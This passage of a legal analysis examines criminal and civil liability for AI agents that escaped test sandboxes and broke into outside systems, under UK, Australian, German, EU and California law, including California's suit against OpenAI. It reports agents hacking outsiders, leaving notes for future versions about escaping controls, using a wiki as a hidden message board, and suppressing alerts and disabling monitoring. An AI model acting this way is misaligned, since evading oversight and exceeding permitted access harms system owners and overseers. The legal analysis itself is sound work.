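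Many of Hawley's fellow Republicans would rather hold back on regulation so that the US can compete with China. Ohm wanted Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability for developers, which would make them responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Strict liability makes sense for compensation, since the developer can insure against the cost and the victim did nothing wrong, but it would be much harsher as a basis for criminal punishment.

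The developer test already sets a low standard for a crime. A developer could be guilty because it *should* have known that its agent could hack, which is negligence, and every leading model can now hack to some degree. In practice, a criminal case would depend almost entirely on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Developers deliberately switch off some safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities, so without clear rules for testing, the bill could discourage these tests. A sensible version would let developers turn off filters if they isolate the test properly and watch it while it runs.

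It is not clear how far the bill has got. Hawley's office "announced" it on 1 October, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so Hawley and Murphy will probably have to start again in the next Congress.

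## Whether it is a crime under British, Australian and European law

A company whose AI agent breaks into a computer by accident has probably not committed a hacking offence in Britain, Australia or most of Europe either. The laws there, like the US one, require a person to have intended the access or known that it was unauthorised. But after several break-ins, a company may find it harder to defend itself under these laws than under US law, because courts can treat people as intending some results that they only expected or accepted. Australian prosecutors can also use a company's culture to prove fault, and Australia is considering a new offence written for AI developers.

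### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Three offences in the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* could apply to a break-in by an AI agent.

**Section 1** is the basic hacking offence and carries up to two years in prison. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorised and the person knows it at the time. The attempt doesn't have to succeed. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer, program or data in mind, so somebody who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find has the necessary intent.

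**Section 3** carries up to ten years in prison. A person commits the offence if they do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and know that the act is unauthorised. They must also intend to impair a computer, program or data, or to hinder access to it, or be reckless about whether the act will do so. Temporary impairment is enough.

**Section 3ZA**, which Parliament added to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in 2015, covers the worst attacks. The act must cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or national security. Human welfare includes supplies of food, water, energy and money, as well as transport, communications and health services. The person must again know that the act is unauthorised, and must intend the serious damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or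 risks death, serious illness or injury, or serious damage to national security. None of the 2026 break-ins seems to have come close to meeting these conditions.

Under sections 3 and 3ZA, doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", which covers people who work through tools. Someone who releases a virus causes what it does to computers they never touch, and someone who orders an agent to wipe a competitor's database likewise causes the deletion. Section 1 doesn't need these words because it already applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function.

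#### Why section 3's recklessness does not cover a careless test

Section 3 probably doesn't cover a company that tests a dangerous agent carelessly. It does cover recklessness, but only recklessness about the effect of an act that the person already knows is unauthorised.

Suppose a man logs in, without permission, to a hospital's server to look around, knowing that his commands might crash it. He can be guilty under section 3 even if he hopes it won't crash. A researcher who carelessly lets a program escape into the same server takes a similar risk, but she lacks the knowledge section 3 requires because she did not know that the program would do anything there.

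Lawyers at HSF Kramer think the section's phrase "causing an act to be done" may be wide enough to cover an autonomous agent, but that a prosecutor would still have to find some human conduct accompanied by the required knowledge. They consider the question untested.

### Applying the British act to an unintended break-in

The agent cannot be the offender. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. The taskforce was writing about civil liability, but the lack of legal personality would also make it difficult for a criminal court to try an AI agent.

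The remaining question is whether the people who ran the agent committed an offence. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Mishcon de Reya concluded that the intent required by section 1 did not appear to be present. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) said it was too early to tell whether anyone had broken the law or who was responsible. Nothing that has come out since then shows the required intent.

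The Computer Misuse Act matters most for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose agent tried to get malicious code into a GitHub project. AISI's staff deliberately gave the agent internet access but did not ask it to deceive anybody or plant code, so they also seem to lack the intent for section 1 and the knowledge for section 3. AISI is also part of a government department, and English courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless it says so or clearly implies it. The Act has no clause that does either, so prosecutors could probably charge only individual officials.

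#### An operator that finds out and does nothing

As under US law, an operator would be at much greater risk of criminal liability if it knowingly left its agent inside someone else's system. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and did nothing except move to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he had a duty to do what he reasonably could about it once he knew.

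*Miller* is a close comparison because an operator that knows about the break-in and can stop the run, but doesn't, has created a danger and is choosing to let it continue. No court has applied *Miller* to an AI agent. A defence lawyer could argue that section 3 punishes acts and not a failure to stop the run, but an operator would be unwise to depend on that argument.

#### An operator that expects another break-in

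Intention also has a broader meaning in English law than in everyday speech. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result, even one they didn't want, if it was virtually certain to follow from their actions and they realised this.

This could matter for repeated accidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time in Anthropic's replica exercise, which is well short of virtual certainty for a single run on the live internet. If an operator ran the exercise ten times and the runs were independent, the chance of no attack in any of them would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

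A court would have to decide whether to consider each run or the whole batch. Section 1 helps the prosecution a little, because the intent need not concern any particular computer. The argument is much weaker for break-ins as rare as those in Anthropic's ordinary evaluations.

#### Who has to have the intent

A company can commit these offences, but prosecutors usually have to prove that someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" had the required intent or knowledge. This makes large companies hard to convict, because the people who start and watch test runs are rarely directors. A 2023 law made companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud, committed by their senior managers, and the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would extend this to all crimes. That would make it easier to attribute a manager's guilt to the company, but prosecutors would still have to prove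 that a senior manager committed the offence.

Developers might also worry about section 3A, which makes it an offence to supply an article, including a program, believing that it is likely to be used for an offence under section 1 or 3. An AI model is a program, and leading developers know that some customers will try to hack with it. However, the Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider whether a tool was made mainly for crime and whether it has a legitimate market. Section 3A also adds little liability for accidental intrusions, because an intrusion that nobody intended is not an offence under section 1.

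### Reform of the British act

The main reform that ministers have discussed would protect well-meaning researchers rather than address break-ins by AI agents. The Computer Misuse Act gives such researchers no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had probed a charity's donation website because he feared it was a scam. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report security flaws, provided they keep to certain safeguards.

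Such a defence would protect people who deliberately enter a system for a good reason. It would not affect a company whose agent enters a system without anyone intending it to, since that company probably doesn't need a defence. Mishcon de Reya also warns that criminals could falsely claim they were only trying to protect a system.

Mishcon de Reya identifies a gap in the law over whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Parliament could partly fill this gap with a small amendment to section 3, so that the offence covers people who are reckless about whether an act is unauthorised as well as those who know it is. The amended offence would cover a laboratory that kept running an agent after several escapes. It would also apply to more security researchers, who are often unsure what they have permission to do, so the amendment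 would make sense only alongside the defence that Jarvis described.

British politicians have so far talked more about regulating AI companies than about changing hacking law. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wants more done about unauthorised activity by agents. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's approach to AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including enforceable containment, mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress. The Computer Misuse Act is not a separate item on the list.

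### Australia's Criminal Code

Australia's federal hacking offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code. Two of them fit the Medicare break-in best. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* names both as laws that could apply when an AI model gets into a system in Australia.

| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 478.1 | Causing unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data | Intending the access or modification, and knowing that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
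| 477.2 | Causing unauthorised modification of data | Knowing that the modification is unauthorised, and being reckless about whether it impairs the data or the computer | 10 years |

Under the code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, which makes the conduct easier to prove. The OpenAI staff who started the agent and connected it to the internet arguably did contribute substantially, even though none of them chose the Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent gained "unauthorised access" and reached non-public files, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

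The program files may not count as "restricted" data, though, because data is restricted only if an access control system limits who can reach it. Services Australia plainly didn't mean to publish the files, but the agent reached them without a password, so a defence lawyer could question whether any system controlled access to them.

Section 477.2 has no such requirement. The agent created a small test file on the server, and adding data counts as modifying it. But the file is unlikely to have impaired anything, and a prosecutor would have to prove that a person knew about the modification and was reckless about its effects.

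The mental element of section 478.1 is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending on skin medicines and expected an answer from published statistics, so it intended the agent to read public data. The code also treats people as intending a result if they are aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events", but nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI expected a research question to end in a break-in. The earlier escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes were a reason to watch agents more closely, but they hardly showed that this one would attack a government website.

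Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, reached a similar view in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). He said AI agents "are a poor fit for offences of this kind", because a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had intent or knowledge. He did not say whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

### Corporate culture as proof of fault

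Australian law has an unusual way around the search for a guilty individual. Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code attributes an employee's conduct to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of their job. It then attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove that permission in any of four ways:

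- The board carried out the conduct intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, or permitted the offence.
- A senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it took proper care to prevent this.
- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

"Corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company as a whole or in the part of it where the activity took place. A prosecutor could therefore focus on the team that tests models rather than on all of OpenAI.

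The code also treats the conduct of a company's "agents" as the company's own, but the term means people with authority to act for it, so an AI agent almost certainly doesn't count. The prosecution would have to treat launching the AI agent as the employee's conduct and rely on the company's culture to prove fault.

This would be hard to prove for the Medicare break-in. The evidence would be that OpenAI ran an experimental model without its full safeguards, connected it to live websites, and did not notice for almost two months what the model had done. That looks like a culture of poor supervision, but the code requires proof of a culture that tolerated unauthorised access or failed to require staff to avoid it. OpenAI could answer that nobody there thought hacking a government was acceptable.

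The argument would be much stronger against a company that knew its agents had broken into outsiders' systems and kept running them the same way. Even if its managers never wanted another break-in, a jury could infer from their conduct that they tolerated it. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions in any field, and no court has considered whether a series of software accidents can establish a company's intention under them.

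### What the Australian government has said about charges

Albanese at first suggested that charges were possible. On 24 September he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). He also said there would "obviously be legal consequences". Services Australia would not tell Information Age whether it planned to go to law enforcement, and OpenAI did not answer when asked if it had broken any laws.

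Some experts wanted a prosecution. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, called OpenAI's cybersecurity "woeful" and said its officers should be held accountable. He argued that the company could easily have prevented the break-in by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University worried that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a precedent. Both have a good case that OpenAI was careless, but the offences above require more than carelessness.

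By 10 November ministers were talking about changing the law. Information Age reported that Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His remark, which compares a computer to a gun, suggests he thinks existing law would accept that excuse.

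The government has accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of AI regulation. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing an AI model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Australia already has an offence of this type for companies that fail to prevent foreign bribery. This type of offence suits AI accidents because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. In the Medicare case, the argument would be about whether OpenAI should have restricted the model's internet access or monitored it better. As described, the offence would cover only developers. A sensible version would also cover operators, because when someone other than the developer runs the agent, as AISI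 did in Britain, the operator may have made the worst mistakes.

### The meaning of "intentionally" in European law

Most European countries base their hacking offences on two texts. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) is a Council of Europe treaty that the UK, the US and Australia have also joined. Directive 2013/40/EU sets minimum standards for EU countries.

Article 2 of the convention requires each country to make it a crime to access a computer system "intentionally" and "without right". Countries may add conditions, such as requiring that the intruder got past a security measure. Article 3 of the directive sets out a similar offence. It includes the security condition and lets countries leave out minor cases.

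Neither the convention nor the directive defines "intentionally". The convention's official explanatory report leaves the word's exact meaning to national law. According to the directive's introduction, the directive does not impose criminal liability on people who act without criminal intent, for example because they do not know that the access was unauthorised. This seems to protect a developer that believed its agent was still inside a sandbox. But the directive sets only minimum rules, so a country could also punish reckless or negligent intrusions.

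Both texts also make companies liable when poor supervision by a senior person allows somebody under the company's authority to commit the offence for its benefit. This rule depends on a person having committed the offence, so weak monitoring at an AI laboratory would not be enough by itself, although it seems to fit the description of poor supervision.

#### Germany

Section 202a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to overcome special protection and gain access to data not meant for you. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence covers only intentional conduct, because section 15 requires intent unless a law expressly covers negligence, and section 202a does not.

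German law defines intention more broadly than English law does. It includes *Eventualvorsatz*, or conditional intent, in which a person recognises that a result is possible and accepts it. Someone who recognises the possibility but seriously trusts that the result won't happen is only negligent.

A first accident would normally count as negligence, because the staff trusted the sandbox. After several escapes, that trust becomes harder to believe. If a manager had written in internal messages that the agents would probably get into somebody's server again and that the results were worth it, a German court could find intent where an English court might find only recklessness. A prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular person thought, because German criminal law does not apply to companies. Companies can, however, be given administrative fines for offences by their managers.

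The protection an intruder overcomes need not be strong. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in plain text in a company's software. A court that took the same view would probably not excuse an intruder for using credentials that others had left exposed, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The case of the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over could be decided differently, because if anybody could edit the wiki, the agents had no protection to overcome.

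### When the agent and the victim are in different countries

Agents often run in one country and break into computers in another, but a court usually has jurisdiction if either the victim's computer or the accused is in its country. The location of the agent's servers matters much less.

For sections 1 and 3 of the British act, a court needs a "significant link" with the part of the UK where it sits, meaning that the accused or the target computer was there at the time. The AISI case has that link because AISI's staff were in Britain, even if everyone the agent contacted was abroad. The Hugging Face attack would have such a link only if the agents entered a server in the UK or an accused employee was working there. Since 2015, the act has also covered British nationals abroad if their conduct was a crime where they were.

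The EU directive requires each country to have jurisdiction over attacks by offenders on its territory and over attacks on computers there. The Budapest Convention also uses territory as the starting point for jurisdiction. Under the convention, countries that claim the same case are to consult, where appropriate, about which should prosecute.

In the Medicare case, Australia's criminal code treats someone who causes an electronic communication to be sent into the country as acting partly in Australia. The offences also cover conduct wholly abroad that has a result in Australia. When the conduct is wholly abroad, a foreign company has a defence if its own country has no corresponding offence, and the attorney-general must consent to the prosecution.

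If the proposed failure-to-prevent offence had the same jurisdiction rules, a Californian developer could argue that its failure happened entirely in California and that US law has no matching offence. Australia's parliament would have to write a broader rule to rule out that defence.

Collecting evidence may be harder than establishing jurisdiction. Sparke Helmore expects problems with both jurisdiction and timeliness, because the records that show what a company knew are likely to be overseas. If OpenAI did not hand over its internal messages, Australian police would normally have to ask the US government for help getting them. Extradition applies only to individuals, and usually only if their conduct is a crime in both countries, so the US is unlikely to extradite an engineer for a reckless accident that its own hacking law doesn't punish. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign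 criminal fines, so collecting a fine would depend on the company's assets and business in the country that imposed it.

### How each law would treat an accident and an ordered attack

In the table, a "repeated accident" means the operator knew its agents had previously broken into outside systems and ran them again in much the same way. An asterisk marks an answer that no court has tested. The last column has no asterisks because courts have long convicted people who used software to break into computers.

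| Law | Mental element | First accident | Repeated accident | Ordered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | Intent to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | No* | Only if the operator knew another break-in was virtually certain* | Yes |
| UK, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairment | No* | Probably not, unless the operator knew what the agent was doing and let it continue* | Yes, if the person intended or risked impairment |
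| UK, section 3ZA | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about serious damage | No* | Probably not, with the same exception* | Yes, if the person intended or risked serious damage |
| Australia, section 478.1 | Intention to cause the access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Probably not* | Possibly, through the company's culture* | Yes |
| Australia, section 477.2 | Knowledge that the modification is unauthorised, and recklessness about impairment | Probably not* | Possibly, through the company's culture* | Yes, if the person risked impairment |
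| Budapest Convention and EU directive | "Intentionally", as national law defines it | No* | Depends on the country* | Yes |
| Germany, section 202a | Intent, including accepting a result that the person knows is possible | No, if staff trusted the sandbox* | Possibly, if a person accepted the risk* | Yes |

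## Civil lawsuits and state enforcement

US states and a nonprofit have taken civil action against OpenAI, because a civil claim can succeed without proof that anyone intended a break-in. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued in September 2026, and California sued on 16 November. California has the easier case because it does not have to show that it lost anything and can ask a judge to control how OpenAI tests its agents. LASST is suing under a California hacking statute, so it must prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. It must also show that it is entitled to sue.

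### Why civil law came first

Several kinds of civil claim do not require the intent or knowledge that hacking law does. Negligence requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care and that somebody suffered damage as a result. A deception claim concerns what the company told the public about its safeguards, so it does not depend on what staff expected the agents to do. Public nuisance concerns a danger to the community, which a court can order the company to remove. A civil claimant also normally has to show only that its account is more likely to be true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

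Negligence would be the natural claim for Hugging Face, though its chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. Much of the company's loss was presumably staff time spent investigating the attack and rebuilding servers, which would be difficult to recover. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas-storage site could not recover lost income from the gas company in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that a compromised server or an altered code repository is damaged property, which is arguable but not settled.

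State attorneys general can avoid this problem. Consumer-protection laws let them sue on behalf of the public without being victims themselves, and usually let them demand documents before they decide whether to sue.

### From a letter to a subpoena

The first action was a letter that fifteen states, led by Iowa's attorney general, sent OpenAI on 3 August, less than two weeks after the company disclosed the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve all relevant records (State attorneys general, 2026). The request covered any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI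 on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The states also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. These demands appear in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, an announcement from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. The model was unreleased and had got out of a test.

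A letter like this is not a court order, so it did not legally require OpenAI to stop testing. The request to keep records had more force, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for failing to. This duty matters here because OpenAI holds almost all the evidence, including the encrypted research model that METR could not run.

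All 15 signatories were Republicans. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that one of them, Alabama's Steve Marshall, had issued a subpoena. OpenAI could decline a request in a letter, but a state can ask a court to enforce a subpoena. Marshall issued his two days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, when the public had only OpenAI's early statements and Hugging Face's account.

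OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed the consent of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure its business in 2025. He gave it after securing concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The resulting agreement was binding and required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which drew on a Politico report.

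California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. His staff were also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI 47 days after the subpoena. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appeared to be the first suit by a US state over the attack.

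### California's case against OpenAI

California is suing the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. It has also listed 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in the state that lets a claimant add people or companies it identifies later. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance provisions of the Civil Code.

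#### Whether the attack was foreseeable

Bonta's central argument is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could break out of. He dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction.

The earlier escapes through Artifactory, the June alert and the July restart all support him. The state has added an allegation that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages in May and June to RubyGems, the public registry for the programming language Ruby, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). RubyGems stopped accepting new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state also alleges that the agents made roughly 17,000 edits to DseWiki, the German-language wiki they used as a message board.

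These incidents help the state only to the extent that OpenAI knew about them, or should have, before July. In the complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs. The distinction matters because a company has to know about a sign to ignore it, while a company that missed one may only have been careless. Carelessness would still support a claim that OpenAI's practices were unsafe, but it would be harder to show that the company acted knowingly.

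Civil courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not each step that led to it. OpenAI will probably answer that nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, or the previously unknown flaw that made it possible. But once OpenAI knew, in early July, that its agents had taken over one of its own servers, an attack on an outsider was a fairly obvious danger. The argument that OpenAI could foresee the harm is weaker for the first escape in May.

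According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, its own responders made the connection. In both versions, OpenAI was unaware for about a week after the attack ended, so the discrepancy does little to weaken the state's case.

#### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law protects consumers as well as competitors. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone and the state cannot identify a customer who was deceived.

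Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested its models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. As part of its evidence, the state cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. It alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring the framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

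This looks like the state's best claim because it depends on comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. A court could find the promises misleading without deciding how predictable the agents were. OpenAI could argue that broad assurances about safety are statements of aims, and that few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests unreleased models. It could also point out that its monitoring raised an alert in June. The state would answer that monitoring is a weak safeguard if staff see an alert and let the run continue.

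#### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. Blocking a public road is the traditional example, but American states have extended the idea to products. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a California case over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted decades earlier. An appeals court had required proof that the companies knew the paint was dangerous when they promoted it, but not that they intended to harm anyone.

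That precedent suits California's theory, since the state says OpenAI knew what its models could do. Identifying the public right that the agents interfered with is harder, because they broke into particular companies and government bodies, each of which could bring its own claim. Bonta argues that anything relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. That danger is real, but a judge may hesitate to treat a risk of future break-ins as an interference that the public is already suffering.

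OpenAI can also argue that it has removed the danger by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The state has evidence of a wider problem. In the complaint, Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). He also cited OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, announced on 25 September and ended on 1 October.

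Other courts may have to consider similar arguments first. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users. Florida filed its case on 1 June, and the Florida Attorney General's Office asked the court to remove a public nuisance. The state also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and added claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). These cases concern alleged harm to chatbot users, so a ruling in one would only partly answer whether escaped agents are a nuisance.

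#### The charge of obstruction

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigators. By his account, it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports his allegation that the company refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

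An investigator needs to know which systems the agents entered, what they took and when anyone at OpenAI noticed, so the total of more than 80 losses of control is of little use by itself.

The suit gives the state a stronger way to find out. In a civil case, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial, and a judge settles disputes over what they must hand over. Unlike METR, California's lawyers can ask about anything relevant to their claims, including why the company restarted its tests. OpenAI can ask the judge to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may not see much of the evidence unless the case reaches trial.

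#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents. He added that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

The fact that Claude also broke into outside systems, and that California has not sued Anthropic, does not help OpenAI much in court. A whole industry can be careless, and judges have long held that following common practice does not prove that a company took reasonable care. If every laboratory had identified the problem before July, that would also make the attack easier to foresee. California has reason to start with OpenAI, since its agents did more damage and it had made specific safety commitments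 to the state.

Pusateri's list of improvements is more useful as an argument against a strict injunction, because a judge who believes OpenAI has already fixed its monitoring has less reason to supervise it.

### What California could win

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The amount is a maximum, and a judge can set a lower one. With two defendants, the most the state could collect is:

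*number of violations × $2,500 × 2*

The result therefore depends on what counts as one violation. The table applies the formula to several possible definitions. The number of customers in the last row is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Violations by each defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
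| Each attacker action that Hugging Face recorded | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian customer who saw a misleading promise | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

If the court counted incidents, the penalty would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and smaller than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court seems unlikely to count every action by every agent, because the law penalises business practices, and a command typed by an agent is hardly a business practice.

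Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger sum, and California courts have used this method before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the company's deceptive communications and fined it $1,250 for each, which implies roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta therefore has good reason to focus on what OpenAI told its customers if he wants a large penalty. He would still have to show how many people in California received the misleading promises and that both defendants were responsible for them.

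He also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and to give up profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua. Those profits may be hard to calculate because most of the agents at Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. The state could argue that unsafe testing helped OpenAI release its commercial models sooner, but it would then have to work out how much of OpenAI's income came from the earlier releases.

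The injunction matters more than most of these sums. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests, monitor them continuously, stop a run when an alert goes off, or let an outsider check its compliance. Breaking such an order would be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing breach would count as another violation. OpenAI would also risk being held in contempt of court. It has already promised similar controls under the White House accord, which has no penalties.

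A judge is not an expert in AI testing, and an injunction detailed enough to enforce could become outdated within months. A vague one, such as an order to use "reasonable safeguards", would leave OpenAI unsure what it had to do. The case could also take years. A settlement in which OpenAI accepts specific controls and regular outside checks might therefore achieve more than a trial, and the 2025 restructuring agreement shows that the two sides can negotiate one.

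### The nonprofit's lawsuit

LASST sued OpenAI in a California state court two months before Bonta did. It argues that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control hundreds of agents it knew were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The suit relies on both section 502 of the Penal Code, California's hacking law, and section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which deals with AI that acts on its own.

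#### Section 502

Section 502 creates crimes and also lets victims sue. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes or alters data. It also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" any computer or network. That phrase fits AI agents because a company can cause access through software without a person entering the commands.

The federal hacking statute requires intentional access, while section 502 requires only knowledge. Under the Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they do not realise that the conduct is illegal. LASST must therefore still prove that OpenAI knew its agents were entering computers without permission, but it does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI thought they were breaking the law.

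The evidence so far shows that OpenAI's staff knew about the escapes before the attack, but not that they knew of any break-in outside the company. LASST could argue that knowing about the escapes was enough, since an agent that gets onto the internet to look for a way to cheat is likely to enter a system it shouldn't. That is a good argument for negligence, but it shows only that a break-in was likely, not that OpenAI knew of one. LASST would have a much stronger case if OpenAI's internal messages showed that someone had seen agents using an outsider's system and left them running.

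#### What section 1714.46 adds

California's legislature passed section 1714.46 in 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the section, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under this rule, OpenAI could not escape responsibility by saying that the agents, and not OpenAI, chose to attack Hugging Face. That is the excuse a company might most naturally offer after an agentic incident. The rule covers both developers and operators, so a developer could not use the defence just because somebody else was running its model.

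But the section only removes a defence. It does not make a company liable whenever its AI does harm, and it expressly allows other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could still argue that the flaw in Artifactory was impossible to anticipate, or that Hugging Face's users were partly to blame for leaving their credentials exposed.

Section 1714.46 also does not establish the knowledge that section 502 requires, because nothing in it treats an agent's written reasoning as something its developer knew. When OpenAI says that its staff were unaware of the attack, it is disputing an element that LASST has to prove rather than blaming the AI. The section would help a claimant much more in a negligence case, which does not require proof of knowledge and in which the company's main excuse might well be that the agent acted unpredictably.

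#### Whether LASST can sue

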